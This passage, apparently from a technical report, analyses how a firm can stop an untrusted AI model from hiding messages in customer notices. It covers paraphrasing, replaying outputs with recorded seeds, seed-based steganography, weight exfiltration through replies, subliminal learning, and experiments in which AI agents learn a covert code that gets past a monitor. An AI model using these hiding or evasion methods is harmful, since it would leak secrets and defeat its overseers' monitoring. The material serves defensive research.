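| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% | 28 | 12 | −32 |
| Active or passive voice | 50% | 52% | 27 | −23 | −21 |
| Invented risk categories | 100% | 95% | 48 | 47 | 42 |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 28 | 29 | 30 |

Gentle rewriting reliably removed only one of the six signals. It left the capitals in the headings, although a simple program could have standardised them. Thorough rewriting disrupted all four signals carried by formatting and wording but had little effect on the two carried by meaning. A faithfulness check would do better against one of these two, the invented risk categories, because nothing in the application supports them.

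A negative gap means the receiver did worse than the sentinel because it still relied on a code that the rewriting had scrambled. This result doesn't prove that the text carries no information, since a receiver might adapt to the rewriting.

The gap also depends on how good the sentinel is. In the test with headings, the sentinel did badly partly because the summaries looked unfamiliar. When it first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which would reduce the original gap from 52 points to about 35.

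These results cast doubt on using rewording as a test for hidden content. Anwar and colleagues describe how Anthropic checked whether a model's reasoning contained hidden information. Anthropic trained one copy of an earlier model on the original reasoning and another on a reworded version, then compared them. If the copies perform equally well, there may have been no hidden message, or the message may have survived the rewording. If the copy trained on the reworded version does worse, the rewording may have removed a message or damaged the facts.

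The firm can measure the gap most easily for codes it plants itself. A tester hides known messages in sample notices, gives the code to one reader but not the other, and measures the gap before and after rewriting. Finding an unknown code is harder because the firm doesn't have the accomplice's key. It could use a second copy of the untrusted model as the receiver, but that copy might pretend not to understand, or the message might be one that only the accomplice can decode. The test also covers only the secrets the firm thinks to ask about. Results from planted codes may not hold for other codes, since Anwar and colleagues tested only simple codes they had taught the models directly.

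### Checking the rewritten notice

Thorough rewriting removes more hidden information than gentle rewriting, but it also damages the content more often. Anwar and colleagues asked a model to compare 600 summaries with their rewritten versions. It judged that gentle rewriting had damaged the content of 3% of them and thorough rewriting 16% (12% to 24% across the six kinds). One rewrite changed "$11,457" to "more than $11,000", another changed annual expenses to monthly ones without changing the figure, and a third changed 12 years to "a decade and a half".

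The damage favoured approval. The researchers also rewrote 2,000 summaries that contained no hidden message. After thorough rewriting, the sentinel correctly approved more applications (74% instead of 71%) but correctly rejected fewer (59% instead of 67%). The vaguer wording seems to have hidden unfavourable figures. Similar wording could make the firm's notices sound more reassuring than its reports.

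If these rates applied to 1,000 notices a day, gentle rewriting would damage 30 and thorough rewriting 160. A checker that catches 90% of faulty notices would miss 3 of the 30 and 16 of the 160. The extra errors would also make a saboteur's deliberate ones harder to pick out.

Other estimates vary with which model judges the rewrites. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), models rewrote complaints in the voices of different people. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged a material change of fact in 3.3% of the rewrites and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%, but they agreed on only 1.8%. Exact dollar amounts changed in 0.3%. The flagged changes also concerned certainty, responsibility and events, and a program that compares numbers would miss many of these.

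Dimgba and Williams's rewriter changed content too. One answer advised graduate students to balance academic work and personal life. The rewrite left this out, added advice to take breaks, and began by saying that coursework, research and a social life "can feel overwhelming". These changes do little harm in general advice, but a similar addition to an incident notice could be false.

Rewriting a text repeatedly distorts it more. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that changes in how certain a text sounds accumulated over five successive rewrites, and *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that small changes of fact and meaning also accumulated. The firm should therefore rewrite each notice once, rather than pass it through several models for extra safety.

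A program can also protect the most important details by replacing each name, date and quantity with a marker before the rewriting and restoring the original afterwards. The marker should cover the whole expression, including the unit and the period, so that a yearly figure can't become a monthly one. The program can reject any rewrite that drops or repeats a marker.

The claim-by-claim check and the check for missing facts have to run on the rewritten notice. If it fails either one, a person should correct it or write a new notice from the report. The firm shouldn't send the original wording, because an untrusted model could then write sentences that the rewriter tends to damage, so that its own version goes to the customer with any hidden message intact.

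## Recomputing the output on trusted machines

Instead of rewriting the notice, the firm can repeat the model's computation on a machine it trusts and check that the notice is exactly what the model should have produced. Programmers developed this kind of check to find back doors in compilers, which translate human-readable source code into binaries, the files that computers run.

### A back door that isn't in the source code

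*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) described altering a compiler in two ways. When the compiler compiled the Unix login program, it added a password that would let Thompson log in as any user. When it compiled its own source code, it added both alterations to the new compiler. Thompson could then delete the alterations from the source code. Anyone who read it would find nothing wrong, but recompiling it with the altered compiler would produce another compiler with both alterations.

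Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, demonstrated a test for such back doors:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler.
2. Use the compiler that this produces to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect binary, bit by bit.

The binary from step 1 normally differs from the suspect one even if nothing is wrong, because two compilers translate the same source into different instructions. But both binaries should behave the same way, so they should produce identical files when they compile the same source. If the files match, the suspect binary contains nothing that its source code doesn't. The second compiler may have back doors of its own, as long as they don't affect this result.

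The test works only if the compiler always produces the same output from the same input. Wheeler's first attempt, on a small compiler called tcc, failed because of two harmless problems, a bug in how tcc handled some numbers and two bytes of leftover memory that ended up in the output. Wheeler also had to avoid comparing a type of file that records when it was compiled. After Wheeler fixed the two problems, the files matched exactly. Wheeler first published the test in 2005. Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), adds a formal proof and applies the test to GCC, a large and widely used compiler, and to a compiler with a deliberate back door.

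A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Wheeler suggests that, for such builds, organisations that users trust could compile the source and publish a hash, a short fingerprint of the correct file. Users could then compare it with the hash of their own copy instead of all compiling the source themselves.

Exact comparison is a strong check because nobody has to decide which differences matter. Wheeler warns that it is extremely difficult to show that a difference between two files is harmless when an adversary may have caused it. If only one output can pass the check, the AI system also cannot hide a message in a file that passes.

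### Replaying the model's choices

A free-text notice has many correct versions, but the computation that produces it has only one correct result once all its inputs are fixed. The random draws are no obstacle, because they come from a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long series of random-looking numbers. In principle, the same report, instructions, weights, settings and seed always give the same notice. The firm can therefore check a notice as follows:

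1. Before the report reaches the model, a separate program chooses a seed and records it.
2. The main server writes the notice using that seed.
3. A trusted server, with its own copy of the weights and software, works out which token the model should have chosen at each position.
4. An ordinary program compares these tokens with the notice.

In step 3, the trusted server bases each choice on the words the main server has written so far. If the trusted server wrote its own notice from the beginning, one different word could change everything after it. Checking is also typically three to ten times faster than writing, because the trusted server can process all the positions at once.

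Because the firm knows the seed, it also knows which word should appear at each point in this particular notice. The inspectors in the theory of steganography know only how likely an honest model is to choose each word, and a careful saboteur can match those odds.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found a similar advantage when checking whether a company was running the model it had promised. A company that secretly used a cheaper, compressed version could make its output look normal on average by adjusting how randomly the model chose tokens. A test based on averages then missed the substitution, but comparing tokens generated with the same seed still detected it.

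### Why honest runs still differ

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can affect the result. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A model server processes several requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of its additions. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different outputs.

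These tiny differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one common method, the software gives each token a score, adds a random number that depends on the seed, and chooses the token with the highest total. A rounding difference can reverse the choice if "customers" totals 7.301 and "clients" totals 7.300, but not if "clients" totals 5.1. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched, and where they didn't, there were typically only two or three plausible alternatives.

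The firm may be able to eliminate even these differences by using the same hardware and software on both servers, including calculation routines that give the same result whatever the size of the group. The tokens should then match exactly. This is harder for a large AI company that uses several kinds of chip.

Replay also requires a copy of the weights, which firms usually don't have when they use someone else's model over the internet. In theory, the model's owner could instead supply a cryptographic proof that the computation was correct. But one system that Karvonen and colleagues cite needed about 30 minutes per token for a model with 13 billion parameters. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tries proving only a sample of the model's layers, on models with up to 70 billion parameters.

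### How much could still get through

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies how well replay protects a model's weights from theft. The attacker has taken over the AI company's server and tries to steal the weights by hiding them in ordinary replies.

This can be described as a game. The attacker receives a string of random bits, which stands for the weights, and must write a reply that lets an accomplice recover the whole string. A warden who knows the seed reads the reply first, and the attacker loses if the warden flags it. A good warden rarely flags honest replies and keeps the attacker's chance of winning hardly better than guessing.

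In the game, the attacker can't use other routes, such as the timing of replies, or tamper with the trusted server or the log of prompts, replies and seeds. The trusted server can check just a random sample of replies, as long as the attacker can't predict which ones.

To measure how much hidden information an attacker could still send, the researchers counted the tokens that the warden would accept at each position. An attacker can hide nothing in a position with one acceptable token, at most one bit in a position with two, and at most three bits in a position with eight. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, the warden reduced the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5% of what was otherwise possible. Stealing a 1-terabyte model through a server that sends out about a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper reports the false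 alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.

The same check would protect the access key in the firm's reports from a tampered server. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that rounding makes more than one token acceptable at only about 2% of positions. If each of these positions has two acceptable tokens, a 130-token notice can carry about 2.6 bits, compared with 40 bits when the server can choose between synonyms. This figure is rough because an attacker might find reports or settings that produce more near-ties between tokens.

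Replay detects a hidden message but doesn't stop it from leaving. The firm can hold each notice until the check is complete, since it already sends notices at a fixed time. If the trusted server is fast enough, the firm should let it write the notices instead. Replay is more useful when the trusted server can't write all the notices but can check them, or at least a sample of them.

### Telling an attacker from rounding noise

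A firm that can't make the tokens match exactly has to decide how many mismatches are suspicious. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found that between 0.40% and 1.75% of tokens didn't match in honest runs of four models. Between 41% and 87% of complete responses contained at least one mismatch, so an alarm for every mismatch would go off too often to be useful.

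The researchers therefore also looked at how close each choice between tokens was. Honest mismatches occurred at about 10% to 40% of the closest near-ties, but at fewer than 0.1% of the positions where one token was furthest ahead. Rounding is thus a much less likely explanation for a mismatch where one token was clearly ahead.

Their test combines this evidence across responses. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by a factor after each response. Suppose at most 10% of honest responses contain a mismatch of a certain size. The test could multiply the score by 5.5 after a response that contains one and by 0.5 after any other response. For an honest server, the average factor is then at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to rise. If an attacker causes such mismatches in half of the responses, the score typically passes 200 after about 11 responses.

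The real test combines seven sizes of mismatch, adjusts the factors as it runs, and raises an alarm at a score of 200. If the honest responses used to set it up are representative, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the firm runs it. A change in the prompts, the model or the server can invalidate this guarantee, so the firm would have to set the test up again.

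The researchers tested two kinds of attacker. One couldn't see the seed, so it had to pick words without knowing which choices would look like rounding errors. The other knew the seed and changed only near-ties. The table shows the results for 1,000 simulated sequences of 250 responses per model. The last two columns describe the fastest of three attacks that used the seed.

| Model | Honest responses with a mismatch | Median responses before an alarm, attacker without the seed | Hidden bits per token, attacker with the seed | Sequences caught, attacker with the seed |
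|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.2% | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87.2% | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.2% | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.8% | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The test caught every sequence from the attacker without the seed and raised no false alarms on honest ones. It did much worse against the attacker with the seed on the two models whose honest runs differed most at positions that weren't close. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it missed an attack that could send about 2,100 bits over the 250 responses, enough for 16 access keys. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that such low rates could make stealing a whole model very slow but don't protect small secrets.

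These attacks also assumed that the accomplice could see the model's probabilities for the leading tokens. The firm's customers can't, which rules out these attacks, but a slower one might need only the text. The firm should keep the seed away from the server that runs the model, for instance by having a separate machine make the random choices.

### When the seed is the message

Replay checks whether the server used the recorded seed, but not why somebody chose it. *Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle, Sander and colleagues, 2026) showed that the seed can carry a 32-bit message. The sender doesn't alter the weights, the software or any of the model's choices. A receiver with the same model can work out the seed from the finished text.

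When the receiver knew the prompt, the researchers recovered the exact seed from 84.5% of texts of up to 500 tokens. They did best on news stories (96% to 97%) and worst on computer code (57%), where usually only one next token is likely. Successful recoveries averaged 34 seconds on one graphics processor. Without the prompt, recovery almost always failed at 100 tokens, but for most combinations of model and subject it always succeeded by 600 to 800 tokens.

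A notice of 130 tokens is shorter than the texts that worked best, but a message of fewer than 32 bits should need less text. Replay would not flag such a notice, because every token would match the recorded seed.

The firm's own program should therefore choose the seeds at random, and nobody who might want to send a message should be able to influence the choice. If the program chooses the seed before the report arrives, the seed can't depend on the access key. The server shouldn't be able to discard a notice and ask for a new seed, because choosing among 1,024 attempts could convey up to 10 bits. The simplest solution is to turn off the random draws, which removes the seed. The notices may become a little more repetitive, but that hardly matters for this use.

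### Tampered servers and untrustworthy weights

A more serious limitation for input-only use is that replay can't detect leaks the model was trained to produce. If somebody has trained the model to hide the access key in its choice of synonyms, the trusted server will run the same weights and choose the same synonyms, so every token will match and the notice will pass. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their method protects against malicious software on the server, but not against a model that reveals its weights as intended behaviour.

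Mächtle and colleagues cite TrojanStego, an experiment in which extra training taught such models to hide parts of their prompts in their output. The models that Westphal and colleagues trained to leak four-character secrets would pass a replay check for the same reason.

The table shows which problems replay would reveal if the trusted server uses a copy of the weights that the firm saved earlier.

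| Problem | Does replay reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The server's software changes words to send a message | Usually, unless it changes only near-ties |
| Somebody alters the weights after the firm saves its copy | Usually, if the alteration affects enough words |
| Somebody chooses the seed to send a message | No |
| The weights already hide messages when the firm saves its copy | No |
| The model makes an honest mistake about the facts | No |

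Double-compiling has a similar limitation. A match shows that the binary corresponds to its source code, but as Wheeler notes, the source code may contain something malicious. Programmers can look for it by reading the source. Nobody can read a model's weights this way, so a successful replay leaves the firm with a file it can't inspect thoroughly.

Replay still helps by limiting what an attacker who controls only the server can do. Apart from near-ties, the notice can contain only what the weights produce from the report, the instructions and the seed. The attacker can't use the notice to send files from the server or a newly written message.

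### What a second model adds

To check the weights, the firm needs a comparison that doesn't use them. It could give the same report to a model from another developer, which is unlikely to contain the same hidden code. But the second model would write a different notice, even if both models were honest. Wheeler's two compilers also produced different files until he used the newly compiled compiler to compile the source again. No similar second step would turn two good summaries into the same text.

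Exact comparison between models is therefore practical only for tasks with one correct output, such as sorting by an explicit rule or filling in a field with a single right value. It also works for converting formats if a program first standardises details such as spacing. For code, the firm can compare only the programs' test results. If a field requires judgement, such as a severity rating with no written rule, two honest models will sometimes give different answers.

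Suppose both models fill in the firm's form, a program accepts only the values on which they agree, and a person settles the rest. The first model can no longer use a field to send a message, because the second model or a person has also chosen every value the customer sees. The first model can still cause a disagreement, but the customer won't see that if the notice arrives on time.

Requiring the two models to agree also catches unintentional mistakes. If each model gets 2% of fields wrong, the mistakes are independent, and each field has three equally likely wrong options, both models will choose the same wrong value about once in 7,500 fields. However, they will disagree on at least one field in about 18% of five-field forms, so a person would have to settle about 180 of the 1,000 forms each day.

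In practice, the two models' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Models learn from much of the same text, and Abdulhai and colleagues found that models from three companies pushed essays in the same direction. A malicious instruction inside the report could also mislead both models. Wheeler recommends a second compiler that no version of the suspect one has compiled. By the same reasoning, the firm should avoid a second model that learned from the first one's outputs, since it may share some of the first one's tendencies.

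If the firm fully trusts the second model and that model does the task well enough, the firm can use its answers without comparing them to the first model's. Comparison is most useful when the firm trusts neither model on its own but thinks the same person is unlikely to have tampered with both.

For free text, the firm could compare the two models' probabilities instead of their words. The theorem in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* requires a reference source, and the second model could serve as one, but the firm would then have to trust that model not to send messages of its own. Two good models may also assign such different probabilities to the same wording that few notices would meet a strict limit on the difference.

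## Limiting repeated use and controlling who receives the outputs

The limits so far apply to one notice at a time, but the firm sends 1,000 a day. A leak that is harmless in one notice can become serious when repeated over a month. A model and a receiver that interact repeatedly can also develop a shared code.

### How small leaks add up

Suppose the reports on one customer contain a 256-bit encryption key, twice as long as the access key. A free-text notice with 40 choices between two words can carry 40 bits, so seven notices can carry the whole key. The five-field form holds 10 bits, so it would take 26. In general, if each notice can take at most N forms, then n notices can take at most Nⁿ forms between them, which gives a simple bound:

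total leak ≤ n · log₂ N bits

The bound holds even if the model adapts each notice to the earlier ones. If the model can delay or prevent a notice, N must count those outcomes too, and if it can affect the order of delivery, the order carries additional bits. The actual leak may be far smaller than the bound. For example, a model that hides the same 10 bits in every notice reveals only 10 bits in total, however many notices it writes.

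The figures of seven and 26 assume that one receiver sees all the notices. A customer who gets two a week would need almost a month to collect seven and three months to collect 26, though several accomplices could pool theirs. The figures also assume that the receiver decodes the notices without errors. If a rewriter makes half of the word choices at random, the 40 bits per notice fall to about 7.55, and sending the key takes at least 34 notices.

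The model also needs the key in its input each time it leaks part of it. If the key appears in only one report and the model has no memory, only one notice can carry any of it, so at least 216 of the 256 bits stay secret. Even if every report contains the key, a model without memory has no record of which parts it has already sent. If it picked one of seven parts at random each time, the receiver would need about 18 notices on average to get them all. More efficient coding could lower that number, but not below seven.

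### Setting a leakage budget

The firm can use the bound to set a leakage budget, the largest number of bits about a secret that may leak before the firm replaces the secret. The idea comes from cryptography. *Leakage-Resilient Cryptography from Minimal Assumptions* uses a model in which an attacker can learn anything about a secret key, in as many steps as they like, as long as the total stays within a fixed number of bits.

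With a budget of 64 bits for the 256-bit key, an attacker who received all 64 would still have at most a 1 in 2¹⁹² chance of guessing the key.

| Bits per notice | Notices that could carry the whole key | Notices allowed on a 64-bit budget |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (free text) | 7 | 1 |
| 10 (five-field form) | 26 | 6 |
| 2 (the same form after checking) | 128 | 32 |

A program can count the notices and alert an analyst when the budget runs out. Replacing a key interrupts the customer's work, so a small budget is disruptive with free text. An ordinary encryption scheme may also fail sooner than one would expect from the count, because its designers assumed that the whole key would stay secret.

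Some secrets can't be replaced. For a one-bit secret, such as whether a customer paid a ransom, the only safe budget is zero. Replacing a key also doesn't help against a message that a saboteur stored in the weights, because the model can send the rest of the message after the key changes.

*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (National Computer Security Center, 1993) addresses the same problem in operating systems. It recommends identifying the covert channels, working out the most each can carry, and handling them under a stated policy. The US Defense Department criteria behind the guide treated channels slower than one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. At one bit per second, a channel would leak the 256-bit key in under five minutes and carry 86,400 bits a day, more than twice what all 1,000 of the firm's free-text notices could carry. For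 a short secret, the firm should therefore limit the total number of bits that can leak, not just the rate.

### How two agents learned a code from ordinary messages

The budget assumes the worst case, in which the receiver already knows the code. *Despite Instructions* tested whether two AI agents could develop a code without prior agreement, on a task much like the firm's.

A security provider's agent knows which of four connections is malicious and is instructed to keep this confidential. It writes a one-sentence summary of a public report that never changes and contains nothing about the connections. A customer's agent reads the summary and chooses one connection to block. Both agents then learn whether the choice was right, which is one bit of feedback, and the provider's agent also sees which connection the customer's agent chose. A monitor compares every summary with the public report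 and blocks anything unsupported or suspicious. The agents keep a record of earlier rounds, but their weights don't change.

A receiver given an honest summary would have to guess, with a 25% chance of being right. In ten games between copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy rose from about 25% to 98.8% after 60 rounds. The monitor approved every final message. In one game, summaries for one connection used the phrase "remains assigned" for the investigation team, while those for another used "continues investigating".

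The researchers repeated the final decisions under two conditions. In the first, they replaced each summary with a standard reply that was the same for every connection. In the second, they kept the summaries but erased the receiver's record of earlier rounds. They also tried four other models as senders, always with Sol as receiver and monitor. The table shows how often the receiver chose correctly.

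| Sender | Original summaries | Standard reply | Receiver without history | Summaries delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 27.5% | 26.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 20.6% | 26.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 21.2% | 20.6% | 94.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 22.5% | 30.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 25.6% | 30.6% | 10.0% |

For Sol and Terra, the controls show that the information was in the wording and that the receiver needed experience to read it. When the researchers swapped in a summary Sol had written for a different connection, the receiver chose that other connection in all 160 tests.

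The other three models failed for different reasons. Luna's summaries were usually accepted but didn't help the receiver. Sonnet scored below chance because nearly all of its final summaries were rejected, and each rejection counted as a wrong answer. Opus formed a channel in three of its ten games. These results don't show that the Claude models can't do this, since the monitor or the format rules stopped many of their attempts. Newer models may also do better than any of the five.

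The agents had a motive because they were instructed to maximise a score that depended on the receiver finding the malicious connection. The firm's model has no such instruction, though an untrusted model might have another motive. Some summaries also weren't strictly faithful, for example claiming that somebody was already reviewing the logs when the report stated only that the logs were available. But a stricter check would not have closed the channel. Among 228 summaries from Sol and Terra that added nothing to the report and contained no obvious letter code, the receiver still got 220 right with its history and 63 without it.

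This channel carried slightly less than two bits per message, so sending a 256-bit key would take more than 128 messages, plus the rounds spent learning. That is slow for one customer but not for a pair of agents that exchange hundreds of messages a day.

Rewording helped much less when the agents could adapt to it. Introducing it after the agents had formed their code cut accuracy to 45%. In three further games, a separate copy of Sol reworded every summary from the first round onward. The receiver learned more slowly but still reached 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%, compared with 100% in matching games without rewording. Three games is a small sample, and the rewriter sometimes changed facts, so the surviving signal may not have been only in the wording. Even so, testing a rewriter only after the agents have formed a code will overestimate how well it works when used from the start.

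### Memory, feedback and delivery

The researchers studied memory and feedback separately in a simpler game. The sender chose one of four prepared summaries, there was no monitor, and each game lasted 24 rounds. Two Sol agents that kept their histories finished at 94.7% accuracy. Erasing the sender's history after every round reduced this to 38.8%, and erasing the receiver's reduced it to 24.7%, no better than guessing.

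The firm should therefore remove memory from both the sending and receiving systems where it can. It already starts a new session for every notice, and it can do the same for any AI agent of its own that reads the notices. Keeping a shorter history isn't enough, because in the 60-round games a receiver that had already learned the code needed only the latest eight rounds to get 95.6% right. But an agent without memory can't learn from earlier incidents or recognize that two of them are related, so a person or an ordinary program has to supply any background it needs. The firm also can't erase what its customers remember or what their software stores.

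Feedback also raised scores. Sol pairs were at 53.8% after eight rounds of the simpler game. By round 24, pairs that kept receiving feedback had reached 87.5%, compared with only 58.1% for pairs that no longer received it. The firm should therefore not tell its model whether a customer opened a notice, complained about it or followed its advice. An analyst can easily include this information in a later report by accident, for example by writing that the customer blocked a connection after the last notice. The firm can keep such outcomes in a field that the model never receives.

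Without feedback from customers' complaints, the model will repeat mistakes it could have corrected. Instead of showing the model the complaints, the firm can have a person review them and revise the model's instructions once a month, which gives the model far less information about any single notice.

Network engineers have made a similar compromise. Kang and Moskowitz's *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* considers a system that sends messages to a more secret one. The sender needs acknowledgements to confirm that its messages arrived, but the secret system can leak information through their timing. The Pump sits between the two systems and controls the flow of acknowledgements, which limits the leak without increasing the average delay. The firm's mail program can likewise handle failed deliveries itself, without reporting anything back to the model.

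Cutting off feedback to the model doesn't stop the receiver from learning. In another test, where signalling was allowed, a program sent messages in a fixed code that conflicted with what Sol expected. Sol got every answer wrong at first but had learned the four-message code by round eight. It learned much of a 16-message code in 24 rounds, but almost none of a 64-message code. In the same way, a receiver that finds out the truth afterwards could learn to read a tampered-with model that always uses the same code. The receiver can also become able to read old notices later. In some games, the sender's choices revealed more by the fourth round than the receiver had learned to read.

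Changing how notices are delivered gives some further protection. If the firm's program sends each batch in random order at a fixed time, neither the order nor the timing can carry a message. Delay also slows any exchange between the model and the receiver. But shuffling doesn't change the content of each notice, and the model can use a few bits of each one to mark which part of a hidden message it contains. Delay is a problem when a customer has to act quickly, so the firm could send urgent warnings immediately from a fixed template and hold the fuller notices for the daily batch.

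Using different models at each end makes a shared code less likely but doesn't rule it out. Sol learned to read some of Opus's summaries, and in the simpler game it read Sonnet's choices well above chance. When the roles were reversed, Sonnet never did better than chance, so the firm would have to test each pair in the direction it plans to use. It would also have to pay for and maintain two models.

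### When outputs become training data

The firm may want to save its notices and use them to train a cheaper model. That model then also receives the outputs, and training on them can transfer things that no reader would find in the text.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the experiment. A "teacher" model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any output that referred to the trait and trained a "student", another copy of the same model, on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. In a similar experiment, a teacher that behaved harmfully passed on that behaviour through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

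Gisler and colleagues' experiment is closer to input-only use. They gave GPT-4.1 nano a favourite animal and had it paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects as faithfully as possible. A second model discarded any paraphrase that didn't closely preserve the meaning, and a filter removed words associated with the animal. Student models trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 points more often and eagles 11.1 points more often than students trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no favourite. The effect was small for elephants and wolves and not statistically significant for owls. The preference for dolphins rose by 18.1 points even when the sentences criticised dolphins. A set of notices could therefore pass every faithfulness check and still be unsafe to train on.

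The main condition for a trait to pass from a teacher model to a student seems to be that the two share an origin. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, cite a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. The evidence on transfer between different models is mixed. Gisler and colleagues cite one experiment that found it, but its filtered text still contained hints of the trait.

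*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) suggests that traits transfer because the teacher's instructions shift its activations in a particular direction, and training on its outputs gives the student a similar shift. Traits that such a shift couldn't produce in the original model generally didn't transfer. Because different models represent the same idea differently, a shift that helps predict one model's numbers may not help predict another's.

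The effect also depends on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it with LoRA, a common, low-compute method that trains a small addition to a model without changing its original weights. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and Blank and colleagues likewise found it only with this kind of limited training. It also depended on context. In one case, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test began with the same standing instructions as the training, and in 12.9% without them. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

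These limits are only partly reassuring. The firm might well choose LoRA to save money, and it would probably use the same standing instructions in training and in daily work. Gisler and colleagues trained their students through OpenAI's service, which doesn't disclose its method, so we can't tell from their result whether full training would prevent the effect.

The firm also shouldn't use the untrusted model to grade another model's work during training. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained student models only on their own outputs and a judge model's scores. The students wrote invented syllables or numbers, and the judge had a favourite animal. In 17 of 46 usable combinations of student, judge, text and animals, the student's preference moved measurably towards the judge's favourite. Most of the shifts were too small to change the student's answers about animals.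 But when the judges preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of these tendencies appeared in the students' answers. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge and student came from different model families.

One defence against subliminal learning is to penalise the student during training for moving away from the original model. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, using a penalty that started strong and gradually weakened. After training on number sequences, the average probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal rose by 3.0 percentage points without the penalty and 0.2 with it. When the training data were worked solutions to maths problems, the penalty reduced the rise from 3.3 points to 0.9, and the students still improved by 22.2 points in maths, compared with 23.0 without it. However,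 one model's improvement was 7.3 points smaller with the penalty, and another model still picked up a noticeable preference for the animal. Paraphrasing the prompts in the training data was a less reliable defence.

Many other defences require knowing which trait to look for, and a firm that distrusts a model usually doesn't know. Testing for the traits it suspects may not be enough either, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that training can also strengthen related traits. Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, works without knowing the trait. It trains copies of one model on different datasets from the same teacher and compares how their weights change. A hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way each time, while the changes from learning each task vary. Removing the common change suppressed the animal preferences with almost no loss of performance.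 However, the method always finds some common change, so a person has to exaggerate it and check whether the model starts behaving strangely. The method also needs varied data, which the firm lacks because it has only notices.

The simplest rule is to keep an untrusted model's outputs out of training. If the firm needs training data, it can use notices that its analysts wrote, though these are fewer and more expensive. If it uses the model's notices anyway, it should train a model from a different family on them and label that model untrusted, as it does the notices.

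### Choosing who receives the notice

How much harm a hidden message can do depends on who or what reads it. The table compares four receivers.

| Receiver | What it might get from a notice | What the firm can do | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | The plain meaning, plus a hidden message if they have the code | Limit how many notices each person sees | Colleagues can't easily cover for each other |
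| A fixed program | Only the values it reads | Send a form with fixed options | Unusual incidents need a person |
| Another model | Injected instructions, and any code it has learned | Remove its memory, tools and feedback | It can't learn from past incidents |
| A copy of the same model | The same, plus any code the two share from the start | Use a different model | The firm has to test and maintain a second model |

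A fixed program is the easiest receiver to control, because it reads only the fields it needs and never learns a new code. But it also acts on instructions without checking whether they make sense, so a false value in one of those fields may do more harm than one in a notice to a person, who can call the firm and ask.

A customer is unlikely to accidentally decode a message hidden in the choice of synonyms, but an accomplice among the customers can decode it with the right software, and the firm can't tell that customer from the others. Customers also remember earlier notices, so a consistent slant may influence them over several months even if no single notice would.

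A copy of the same model is the riskiest receiver because the two may arrive at the same code before they exchange anything. In *Despite Instructions*, pairs of Sol agents had to match 64 values with 64 sentences about the weather. They were allowed to signal openly but not to discuss a code. Before any practice, the receiver identified 87.5% of the values, compared with under 2% by chance. It did about as well with 64 meaningless strings of letters, which both agents could have put in alphabetical order. Sentences with no obvious order were harder, and with four ordinary sentences about an inspection, a new receiver did no better than chance at first. When Rippin and colleagues asked copies to plan an undetectable scheme separately, the copies didn't choose all the same settings. A simple code may still be enough to send a few bits, and removing memory doesn't remove expectations already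 in the weights.

The firm's own checker and rewriter are receivers too, which is another reason not to use copies of the untrusted model for those jobs. The firm has less control over outside receivers. A customer may forward a notice to a colleague, or use an AI assistant that runs the untrusted model, summarises incoming mail and remembers earlier messages. The firm can ask customers not to do this, but it can't check whether they comply. When it sets the capacity of each notice, it should assume that the most capable receiver that might plausibly read the notice will do so, even if the notice is addressed to a person.

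## Judging which risks the restriction reduces

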